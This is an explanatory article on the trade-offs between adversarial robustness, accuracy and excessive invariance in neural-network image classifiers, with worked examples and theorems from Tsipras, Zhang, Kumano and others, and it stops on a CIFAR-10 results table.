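# Conflicts between adversarial robustness, accuracy and excessive invariance in neural networks

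## What do robustness, accuracy and excessive invariance mean?

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to give the same answer when someone slightly changes its input. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a change too small for a person to see could make an accurate image-recognition network mislabel a picture. Researchers have since found ways to train networks that resist such changes, and ways to prove that no harmful change of a given size exists. Both can have drawbacks, because a network that resists small changes often labels ordinary inputs less accurately. It may also give the same answer after a change that has altered the correct one, a fault that researchers call excessive invariance.

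Handwritten digits are the usual test case, and MNIST is a standard dataset of them. Each MNIST image is a greyscale grid of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier is a function that takes those 784 numbers and returns a label, here one of the ten digits. Typically the network computes a score for each digit and returns the digit with the highest score. Its standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly, so a network that labels 9,900 of 10,000 correctly has a standard accuracy of 99%. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) shows a handwritten 7 beside two variants, one slightly brighter and one with a stray dot in the corner. Any reader would call all three a 7, but a high standard accuracy does not guarantee that the network will, because it is measured only on the images in the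 test set.

### The size of a change

A perturbation is the change itself: a list of 784 numbers, one to add to each pixel. To speak of "small" perturbations one needs a way to measure them, and the literature mostly uses three norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If one pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and the rest stay put, the ℓ0 size of the change is 1, the ℓ2 size is √(0.3²) = 0.3, and the ℓ∞ size is also 0.3. The norms come apart once more pixels move:

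| Change to a 784-pixel image | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One pixel goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel moves by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Twenty pixels go from 0 to 1 | 20 | about 4.5 | 1 |

A robustness requirement specifies a norm and a perturbation radius ε, the largest change it covers. With ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, the requirement covers a faint shift of the whole image but not the addition of a single white speck. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity. For example, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 into a 5 by changing twenty pixels.

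### Robust error

The standard score for robustness is the robust error. For a classifier f and a radius ε,

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

Here x is an image drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, y is its label, and Δ is a perturbation. The term in braces equals 1 if the classifier's answer on the perturbed image differs from y, and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum counts an image as a failure if any perturbation within the radius causes an error, and the expectation averages over images. Robust accuracy is one minus this average.

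Suppose a network labels 99 of 100 test images correctly, but for 9 of those 99, some change within ε flips its answer. Its standard accuracy is 99% and its robust accuracy is 90%. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) define robust error as the sum of natural error (the 1%) and boundary error (the 9%, from images too close to the line where the classifier's answer switches). Robust error therefore can't be lower than natural error.

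The formula compares the classifier's answer on the perturbed image with y, the label of the original image. If a perturbation within the radius really turns a 3 into a 5, the answer "5" therefore counts as an error.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call this the "constant in the ball" notion of risk, where the ball is the set of inputs within the radius. They contrast it with an "exact in the ball" notion, which compares the classifier's answer on each changed input with the right answer for that changed input. In their parity task, the input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. Flipping one of those bits always flips the correct label, so a perfect classifier has an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero but, at a radius of one bit, a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100%.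 *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) describes the two notions as "in some respects contradictory".

Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version, but the constant version has spread because anyone can compute it from the test set's labels. Computing the exact version requires knowing the right answer at every point in every ball.

### Training for robustness and proving it

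Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its loss, a graded measure of how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst perturbation instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

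where θ stands for the weights and L for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network: find the change within the radius that makes the loss on this image as large as possible. The outer minimum is the training step, which moves the weights so that the attack does less damage. Then the attack starts again on the updated network.

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner problem. It repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the image back inside the radius if it has left. Their best MNIST network kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 46%. Training this way is slow because each update of the weights needs new attacks. It can also lower standard accuracy, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness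 May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that on some tasks a network cannot have both high robustness and high accuracy.

A harmful perturbation may exist even when an attack fails to find one, so attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that the network's answer is constant within the radius around a given input. Many tools build one by taking a whole set of images, such as every image whose pixels lie within 0.1 of the original 7, and computing upper and lower bounds on each layer's outputs. If the lower bound on the score for "7" exceeds the upper bound for every other digit, the network must classify every image in the set as a 7. If the bounds are too loose to prove this, the tool can split the problem into smaller cases and try again. Another method, randomised smoothing, takes the network's most common answer over many noisy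 copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

Verification tools now compete against each other. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical task, in which a tool gets one MNIST classifier, one image, one value of ε and a time limit, and must prove the property or produce a counterexample. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Even a correct proof may not hold for the running network in borderline cases, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while the network rounds.

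A larger caveat is that a certified answer can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input on which the network's answer differs. If the network takes a 7 for a 2, it may be possible to certify the "2", and an image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. A lower bound on robust accuracy therefore counts only the test images that have a certificate and that the network classifies correctly.

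### The true label and two ways to fail

So far, "correct" has meant matching the label in the dataset, but altered images have no such label. Tramèr and colleagues therefore assume a labelling oracle, 𝒪, which gives every possible input its true label, or ⊥ if no label applies. For digits, the oracle is people looking at the image. Tramèr and colleagues use the oracle to define two kinds of adversarial example. Both start with a test input x that the classifier labels correctly and alter it to produce x\*.

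| | Sensitivity-based | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε |
| Predicted label | changes: f(x\*) ≠ f(x) | stays: f(x\*) = f(x) |
| True label | assumed to stay: 𝒪(x\*) = 𝒪(x) | changes: 𝒪(x\*) ≠ 𝒪(x), and 𝒪(x\*) is not ⊥ |
| Starting from a 3 | people still read 3, the classifier answers "8" | people now read 5, the classifier still answers "3" |

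The formal definition of a sensitivity-based example depends only on the size of the change and the predicted label. It assumes the radius is small enough that no change within it alters the true label. If that assumption fails, a change within the radius can turn a 3 into a 5, and a classifier that correctly changes its prediction to 5 counts under the definition as fooled by a sensitivity-based attack.

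The bound on the size of the perturbation in invariance-based examples is also deliberate. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, defined these examples without a bound. Tramèr and colleagues objected that this makes the attack trivial, because given an image of an 8, an image of any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would qualify, however different the two images are.

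### Why a partial requirement stands in for the whole

It would be better to require that f(x) = 𝒪(x) everywhere. This is sometimes possible for conventional software. Albarghouthi recalls that in 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small program always returns the factorial of its input, which has a mathematical definition. There is no such definition of the digit that a person would see in a given set of 784 numbers. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because people use machine learning when they cannot define a task precisely, but a proof of correctness needs a precise definition.

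What people can write down is local robustness. In the form that Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, give, it requires of an input x that

$$\forall x'.\;\; \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon \implies f(x)=f(x').$$

The formula can be applied to any classifier and any kind of input, and they argue that this is why research on verifying networks has centred on it. It is a partial specification, a formal requirement that covers only part of the desired behaviour. Albarghouthi notes that one would also like predictions to be stable under rotation, changes in contrast, photo filters and so on, but "we have to choose some".

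One limitation of the formula is that it doesn't cover every input the network will meet in use. Ideally a requirement would, but Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. Requirements usually cover small regions around known examples instead, which can leave out most inputs. Geng and colleagues give an example from a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. In one head-on scenario, the regions around three reference points covered 4.23% of the inputs that belong to the advice "weak left".

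The more serious omission is that the formula does not include the true label, so it does not require correct classification even inside the regions. A network that classifies a 7 as a 2 satisfies the formula if it also classifies all the neighbouring images as 2s. If the ball around a 3 contains an image that people read as a 5, a network that satisfies the formula must misclassify at least one of the two.

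### The classifier that always answers "3"

A classifier that answers "3" for every input is an extreme example of the gap. On a test set with equal numbers of all ten digits, its standard accuracy is 10%. No perturbation changes its answer, so it has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, it satisfies local robustness at every image and every radius, and its robust accuracy is also 10%. A verifier would certify every test image, including the 90% that the classifier gets wrong. But if a 3, which the classifier labels correctly, is redrawn as another digit and the change fits within the radius, the result is an invariance-based adversarial example. Jacobsen and colleagues call such a model trivially robust but arbitrarily vulnerable to invariance-based attack.

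A classifier that gives every image the same label is useless, and its low standard accuracy shows this, but its robust error can still be as low as any classifier's. With ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, a uniformly grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, lies within the radius of every image in the dataset. A classifier can give that grey image only one label. If the label is "3", every image of another digit counts as a failure. No classifier can therefore exceed a robust accuracy of 10%, and the constant classifier reaches that limit.

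Zhang and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε with alternating labels. The perfect classifier has a natural error of 0 but a robust error of 1, because every point is within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 1/2 and a robust error of 1/2, which is the lowest possible robust error. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states that when the perturbation radius covers the whole input space, a constant function minimises the constant-in-the-ball risk, while the true labelling minimises the exact-in-the-ball risk.

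Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness involves at least three properties: accuracy, sensitivity and invariance. They show that this also applies to good classifiers, using one that must tell which of two concentric spheres a point in 500 dimensions lies on but ignores 10 of the coordinates. It is right nearly 100% of the time on finite test data. However, an attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until the classifier's answer changes, which is a failure of sensitivity, or move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the answer, which is a failure of invariance. Sensitivity attacks find no adversarial examples on the inner sphere, and invariance attacks find none on the outer one.

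Accuracy, robustness and excessive invariance therefore need separate measurements. Standard accuracy and robust error can both be measured with the labels that come with the test set. Measuring invariance takes more work because the altered images need true labels of their own, which for handwritten digits means asking people to read them.

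## Can a task force a choice between robustness and accuracy?

Networks often lose some standard accuracy when adversarial training makes them robust. The loss could come from the training method, in which case a better method might remove it, or it could come from the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues designed a task simple enough to analyse by hand and proved that no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust on it.

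### One strong feature and many weak ones

The task has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

The strong feature, x₁, matches the label y with probability p. The d weak features are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. In an example with p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, a classifier that answers with the sign of x₁ is right 95% of the time, while one that answers with the sign of a single weak feature is right only 54% of the time.

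Together, though, the weak features are very informative. Averaging them leaves the mean at ηy but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√d. With 900 features, the average is normally distributed with a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/30. Its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.2, the perturbation radius in the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker subtracts 0.2 from each weak feature when the label is +1 and adds 0.2 when it is −1. This shifts the mean of each weak feature by 2η, from 0.1y to −0.1y, which is its mean under the other label. The average of the weak features is now three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero and predicts the label correctly 0.13% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because it equals +1 or −1 and reversing it would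 take a change larger than 1.

For other radii, the robust accuracy of averaging is Φ((η − ε)√d), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z:

| Perturbation radius ε (ℓ∞) | Average of 900 weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 99.65% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.13% | 95% |

The attack can be much smaller if there are more weak features. With 90,000 of them, η = 0.01 is enough for the same 99.87% accuracy, and a change of 0.02 in each feature reverses the result.

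Whether a feature is robust also depends on which changes are allowed, and so on the choice of norm. Changing 900 features by 0.2 each is a small step in the ℓ∞ norm, but it has length 6 in the ℓ2 norm, while an ℓ2 change of length 1 is enough to erase the strong feature. Against ℓ2 changes just short of length 1, averaging has a robust accuracy of about 97.7%, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

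### Why no classifier escapes

A cleverer classifier might combine the strong and weak features and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues ruled this out. They proved that if any classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task, then against ℓ∞ changes with ε ≥ 2η

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95 the fraction equals 19, so every percentage point of standard error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy:

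| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

The proof mostly tracks how often x₁ agrees with the "weak label", meaning the label whose distribution the weak features follow. On unaltered inputs, the weak label is always correct, and x₁ agrees with it in 95% of cases. The attack flips the weak label on every input, so under attack the weak label is always wrong and x₁ disagrees with it in 95% of cases. The classifier cannot distinguish an attacked input from an unaltered one with the same features, so it has to treat them alike.

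Let α be the probability that the classifier answers against the weak label when x₁ agrees with that label, and β the probability that it does so when x₁ disagrees, both averaged over the two labels. Answering against the weak label is a mistake on an unaltered input and a success on an attacked one, which gives

$$\begin{aligned}\text{standard error} &= p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta,\\ \text{accuracy under attack} &= (1-p)\,\alpha + p\,\beta.\end{aligned}$$

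Because p is at least 1/2, each term in the second line is at most p/(1−p) times the term above it. The standard error is at most δ, so the accuracy under this attack is at most δp/(1−p). Robust accuracy can't be higher than this, since an attacker can use the shift by 2η or a more effective perturbation.

The 19% ceiling also follows from counting cases. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy makes one mistake per 100 unaltered inputs, so it can follow x₁ in at most one of the five cases where x₁ and the weak label disagree. Under attack, they disagree in 95 cases, and following x₁ in a fifth of them gives 19 correct answers.

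Robust accuracy also cannot exceed standard accuracy, and the two limits meet at 95%. So no classifier on this task has a robust accuracy above 95% once ε is at least 0.2, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches that maximum.

### What the theorem depends on

The most important assumption is that p is below 1. If the strong feature always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust for any ε below 1.

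The theorem also requires that x₁ be the only robust feature. If the task had three independent strong features, each right 95% of the time, a majority vote among them would be right 99.3% of the time, with or without an attack. Most of the conflict between robustness and accuracy would then disappear. Finally, the attack has to be large enough. If ε is well below η, the shifted weak features are still positively correlated with the correct label, as the first rows of the earlier table show.

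More training data would not help, because the theorem covers every classifier, including one built by somebody who knows the distribution exactly. In the example, the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible standard error, weighs x₁ and the weak features by the strength of their evidence. Its standard accuracy is 99.95%, but its accuracy under the shift is about 0.6%. Tsipras and colleagues contrast this with a task that Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had studied, where robustness requires more data than accuracy does but a learner with unlimited data can have both.

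Adversarial training resolves the conflict in favour of robustness, as the case of linear classifiers shows. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The worst ℓ∞ change lowers the score for the correct label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. One unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to that score on average, but the worst change lowers it by ε, which is at least 2η, so adversarial training reduces that weight to zero. One unit of weight on the strong feature adds 0.9 on average when p is 0.95.

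Tsipras and colleagues proved this for support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, assuming that η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. With η = 0.1, the first condition requires at least 1,600 weak features. Ordinary training gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, whereas adversarial training makes both accuracies equal to p.

They also looked for this mechanism in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels almost uncorrelated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε. Ordinary training on only the pixels most correlated with the label produced a robust classifier. Past a certain point, adding less correlated pixels raised its standard accuracy but lowered its robustness. This is evidence that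 digits have fragile but useful features of the kind the theorem describes, although linear classifiers are much simpler than the networks people use.

### Errors near the boundary

The conflict can also be seen in the two parts into which Zhang and colleagues split robust error: natural error, and boundary error from correctly labelled inputs within ε of the decision boundary. The split by itself does not imply a trade-off, since one classifier might have the lowest value of both terms. The conflict arises when lowering one term raises the other. Zhang and colleagues' example of strips with alternating labels, each of width ε, is an extreme case, and it is useful to set it beside the task with strong and weak features (percentages rounded):

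| Task | Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak features, ε = 0.2 | average of weak features | 0.13% | 99.73% | 99.87% |
| Strong and weak features, ε = 0.2 | strong feature alone | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Alternating strips of width ε | Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating strips of width ε | constant answer | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The strips show that the conflict can arise without noisy features. In the first task the strong feature is sometimes wrong, but on the strips a point's position determines its label. The conflict there depends on how wide the strips are relative to the radius. If each strip were ten times as wide as ε, about a fifth of the points would lie within ε of an edge, so the Bayes classifier would have a robust error of about 20%, well below the constant classifier's 50%.

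Researchers disagree about whether a change of answer at the edge of a strip should count as an error, since the new answer is correct for the new point. Zhang and colleagues took the definition as given and used their split between the two kinds of error to design TRADES, a training method that lets the user choose how much weight each kind gets.

### Broader families of tasks

Both examples are hand-built, so one might suspect that they are freaks. Recent theorems cover wider families of tasks.

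*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified, linear version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The network receives demonstrations, which are labelled examples of a new task, and then an input to label. It has to infer the task from the demonstrations without changing its weights.

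In each task, the inputs labelled +1 form a normally distributed cloud, and the inputs labelled −1 form its mirror image on the other side of the origin. Every task uses clouds of the same shape but rotates them differently. Suppose that in direction i the cloud's mean is μᵢ and its variance is λᵢ. The Bayes classifier gives that direction the weight μᵢ/λᵢ, so a direction with little variance counts for a lot, even if its mean is small. But low variance is no protection against an attacker, who can shift an input equally far in any direction. The classifier with the lowest robust error therefore uses the weight

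$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},$$

where τ is zero when ε is zero and grows with ε.

Whether the two classifiers differ depends on r, the number of distinct variances among the directions with nonzero mean. If r = 1, adding τ shrinks every weight by the same factor, so the classifications stay the same and robustness does not reduce accuracy. If r is 2 or more, adding τ changes the weights' proportions. Kumano proved that adversarial training then loses a constant amount of standard accuracy for any ε above zero, even with infinitely many training tasks and demonstrations. Ordinary training also falls short of the best possible robust accuracy by a constant amount.

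The constant can be small. Take a cloud with two directions, both with a mean of 1, and with variances of 1 and 1/4, so that r = 2. Let the attacker move inputs by up to 0.94 in the ℓ2 norm:

| Classifier | Ratio of the two weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest standard error | 1 : 4 | 98.7% | 69.0% |
| Lowest robust error | 1 : 1.6 | 97.9% | 73.9% |

Requiring robustness lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point here, compared with almost five points in the task with strong and weak features. The theorem guarantees only that the drop is greater than zero.

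Kumano's result assumes normally distributed inputs, a network with at least r layers, a smooth loss function of a standard type, and a radius smaller than the distance from the origin to the centre of the cloud. It also assumes that all tasks share the same means and variances apart from the rotation. Kumano also tested more realistic six-layer transformers on photographs. On pairs of classes from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, and because they had limited training data, their results can't show how much of the lost accuracy was unavoidable.

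There are also limits on how bad the conflict can get. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, asked how far a robust classifier's boundary can stray from that of the Bayes classifier. They took the classifier with the lowest robust error, compared the region it labels 1 with the region the Bayes classifier labels 1, and measured the largest distance from a point in either region to the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space,

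$$\text{distance}\;\le\;\begin{cases} C\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners,}\\ C\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth,}\end{cases}$$

where C (a different constant in each case) depends on the task and the norm but not on ε.

Corners matter because rounding them off shortens the boundary, which leaves fewer inputs near it. Rounding off a corner to a depth of s reduces the robust error by an amount proportional to εs, but it also mislabels some points, which adds error proportional to s³. The two effects balance when s is proportional to √ε. Morris and colleagues use a calculation like this to argue that their bound is the best one can expect.

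They assume that the classifier may draw a boundary of any shape and that inputs can occur everywhere in the space. They also assume that the probability densities of the two labels vary continuously, and that the gap between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. Close to that boundary, the two labels are then almost equally likely, and further away one becomes clearly more likely. Under these conditions, a classifier whose boundary is slightly off the Bayes boundary loses little accuracy, because either label was almost equally likely for the inputs it mislabels.

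Morris and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for finite training sets, but the number of examples it requires grows at least as fast as ε to the power −1.5d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a 784-pixel image and ε = 0.1, that is more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ examples, so in practice the theorem describes what a perfect learner could do.

This result is compatible with the trade-off found by Tsipras and colleagues because the two results hold different things fixed. Morris and colleagues fix a task and bound the displacement as the radius shrinks, while Tsipras and colleagues tie the radius to the task by requiring ε to be at least 2η. Morris and colleagues try to explain the difference by describing the earlier trade-off as one for linear classifiers, but it holds for all classifiers, and only the theorem about adversarial training is limited to linear ones. The task used by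 Tsipras and colleagues also breaks the assumption of continuous densities, because the strong feature takes only two values, but it behaves similarly at small radii. At ε = 0.01, averaging still has a robust accuracy of 99.65%. At larger radii, a bound of Cε may be uninformative, because C can be so large that the bound exceeds the distance between the classes.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (November 2026) studies excess error, meaning error above the lowest achievable level. Its main result is that excess robust error is comparable to ordinary excess error plus a term for the susceptibility of the boundary, much like Zhang and colleagues' sum. It then derives a curve showing how far the susceptibility can be reduced for a given amount of ordinary error. Even a learner who knows the distribution must give up some accuracy for robustness, but this worst-case result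 applies to the least favourable tasks in a class, not necessarily to every task.

### From some tasks to image recognition

A theorem about a constructed task proves that some tasks force a choice between robustness and accuracy, but not that image recognition is one of them. Zhao (2026) keeps this distinction in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, by introducing the trade-off with the words "there are distributions where". *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark of the accuracy that robust networks give up, is less careful. It credits Tsipras and colleagues with showing that the trade-off is "inherent, not merely an artifact of suboptimal training". That is correct for the task they constructed, but they wrote only that their analysis "potentially explains" the accuracy loss in real networks.

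Extending the theorem to photographs would require showing that the features that survive changes of size ε are not enough for high accuracy. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) finds that the trade-off in the models it analyses is due entirely to non-robust features. It leaves open how to replace those features with robust ones without losing accuracy. Whether that is possible depends on what photographs contain. In the constructed task, going from one strong feature to three raised the limit on robust accuracy from 95% to above 99%, but no theorem here gives the corresponding number for photographs.

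People are the obvious counterexample, since they read digits accurately and faint changes to the pixels don't mislead them. Tsipras and colleagues give two replies. The first is that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. This weakens the counterexample for those benchmarks but hardly for digits. The second is that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may still get their accuracy from brittle features, in which case robust training would lower it. This second reply seems right, but it also means that a measured drop in accuracy can't settle whether the task forces a choice. The drop could occur because no classifier is both accurate and robust, or because training failed to find one that is.

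## Does the trade-off come from the data, the training or the definition?

Networks lose accuracy when they become robust, and researchers have attributed this loss to the data, the training, and the usual definition of robust error, which can count a correct answer as a mistake. The cause matters in practice because better training cannot help if no classifier is both accurate and robust, and a new definition will not fix a network that an invisible change to its input can still fool.

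### How far apart are the classes?

If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them lies within ε of both. A classifier can give the halfway image only one label, so it must fail the robustness requirement on at least one of the originals. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, therefore measured class separation, the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, in four image datasets. They used the ℓ∞ norm and searched the training set for each image's nearest neighbour from another class:

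| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some ImageNet classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Two of these datasets needed cleaning. SVHN contains one very noisy image and one image that appears twice with different labels, which makes its separation zero. Yang and colleagues removed these three examples out of 73,257 to get 0.094. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two other very noisy images. Apart from these exceptions, every separation is more than 2ε, so no image halfway between two differently labelled examples is close enough to both to prevent robustness.

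Yang and colleagues also proved that separated classes always allow a perfect classifier. Let 𝒳ᵢ be the set of all inputs with label i, and let dist(x, 𝒳ᵢ) be the distance from x to the nearest member of that set. Suppose that any two classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier simply picks the label whose class is nearest. Now take an input x with label y and add a change Δ shorter than r. For any other label j,

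$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{dist}(x+\Delta,\mathcal{X}_y)&\le\|\Delta\|<r,\\ \mathrm{dist}(x+\Delta,\mathcal{X}_j)&\ge \mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}_j)-\|\Delta\|>2r-r=r.\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because x itself belongs to class y. The second holds because moving an input by some amount cannot bring it closer to a class by more than that amount. Class y is therefore still the nearest, and the classifier still gives the correct answer. With MNIST's separation of 0.737, this argument would hold for every ε up to about 0.36.

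The argument is limited because the theorem concerns the classes' supports, meaning every input that could occur with a given label, while the measurements cover only a finite sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that any close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should still be possible on those sets. They also point out that Tsipras and colleagues proved their trade-off on a task whose classes are not separated, because its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its weak features are unbounded.

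However, a sample of 60,000 examples from that task, with 900 weak features each, would pass the same test. Two examples with opposite labels differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so across 900 features at least one difference is nearly always large. Among the 900 million pairs with opposite labels, the smallest ℓ∞ distance would be about 3.2, which is 16 times the radius of 0.2. The sample would look better separated than MNIST, yet no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 95% on new examples. In high dimensions, a large separation between sampled examples is weak evidence about the distribution they came from.

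Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, reached the opposite conclusion about CIFAR-10. Some photographs have doubtful labels, such as a picture that looks like a cat but may show the back of a dog, and even the best classifier makes some mistakes on them. Requiring one answer throughout a ball in effect blurs each class over the ball's width, which makes the classes overlap more. Zhang and Sun estimated that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best certified robust accuracy achieved rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

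If the classes are more than 2ε apart, blurring them by ε creates no overlap and the ceiling is 100%. So the two papers disagree about the distribution itself. Nobody knows that distribution, so Zhang and Sun had to estimate the overlap from the dataset, and their ceiling is only as reliable as that estimate.

Accuracy and robustness can also be compatible when the classes are not separated. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the inputs fill two squares with a gap of width 2 between them. A random 70% of the labels in the right-hand square are +1, as are a random 30% in the left-hand square. Both labels occur throughout each square, so the class separation is zero. But the Bayes classifier can switch its answer in the middle of the gap, one unit away from either square. When Suggala and colleagues trained linear classifiers adversarially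 on 100,000 examples, the standard error stayed at 30%, the lowest possible value, for every ℓ∞ radius up to 1, and only larger radii could raise it.

The trade-off therefore depends on how many inputs lie near the Bayes classifier's boundary. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) call the share of inputs within a chosen radius of that boundary the margin rate. They proved that if the margin rate is 1%, the classifier with the lowest robust error has a standard error at most one percentage point above the minimum. However, they also constructed a task with perfectly predictable labels and a clear gap between the classes, in which any radius slightly too large makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs.

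A dataset may have a wide margin for most images and a narrow one for a few. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which a small share of hard examples, whose margin is smaller than ε, creates the conflict between accuracy and robustness. As the number of hard examples in the training set increases, the adversarially trained classifier's standard accuracy on hard test examples rises and its robust accuracy on them falls. Both accuracies fall on examples with a margin above ε.

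### Good classifiers that training misses

If an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs, training has so far failed to find it. Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in two properties of trained networks. The first is local smoothness. Their perfect classifier works because its scores change slowly as the input moves, so they measured how fast a network's output can change within ε of a test image, relative to the size of the change. The second is the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training images and on new ones. On CIFAR-10, with attacks of size 0.031, they found:

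| Training method | Standard accuracy, training / test | Robust accuracy, training / test | Rate of output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% / 93.8% | 0% / 0% | 426 |
| Adversarial | 99.8% / 83.5% | 93.5% / 43.5% | 26 |
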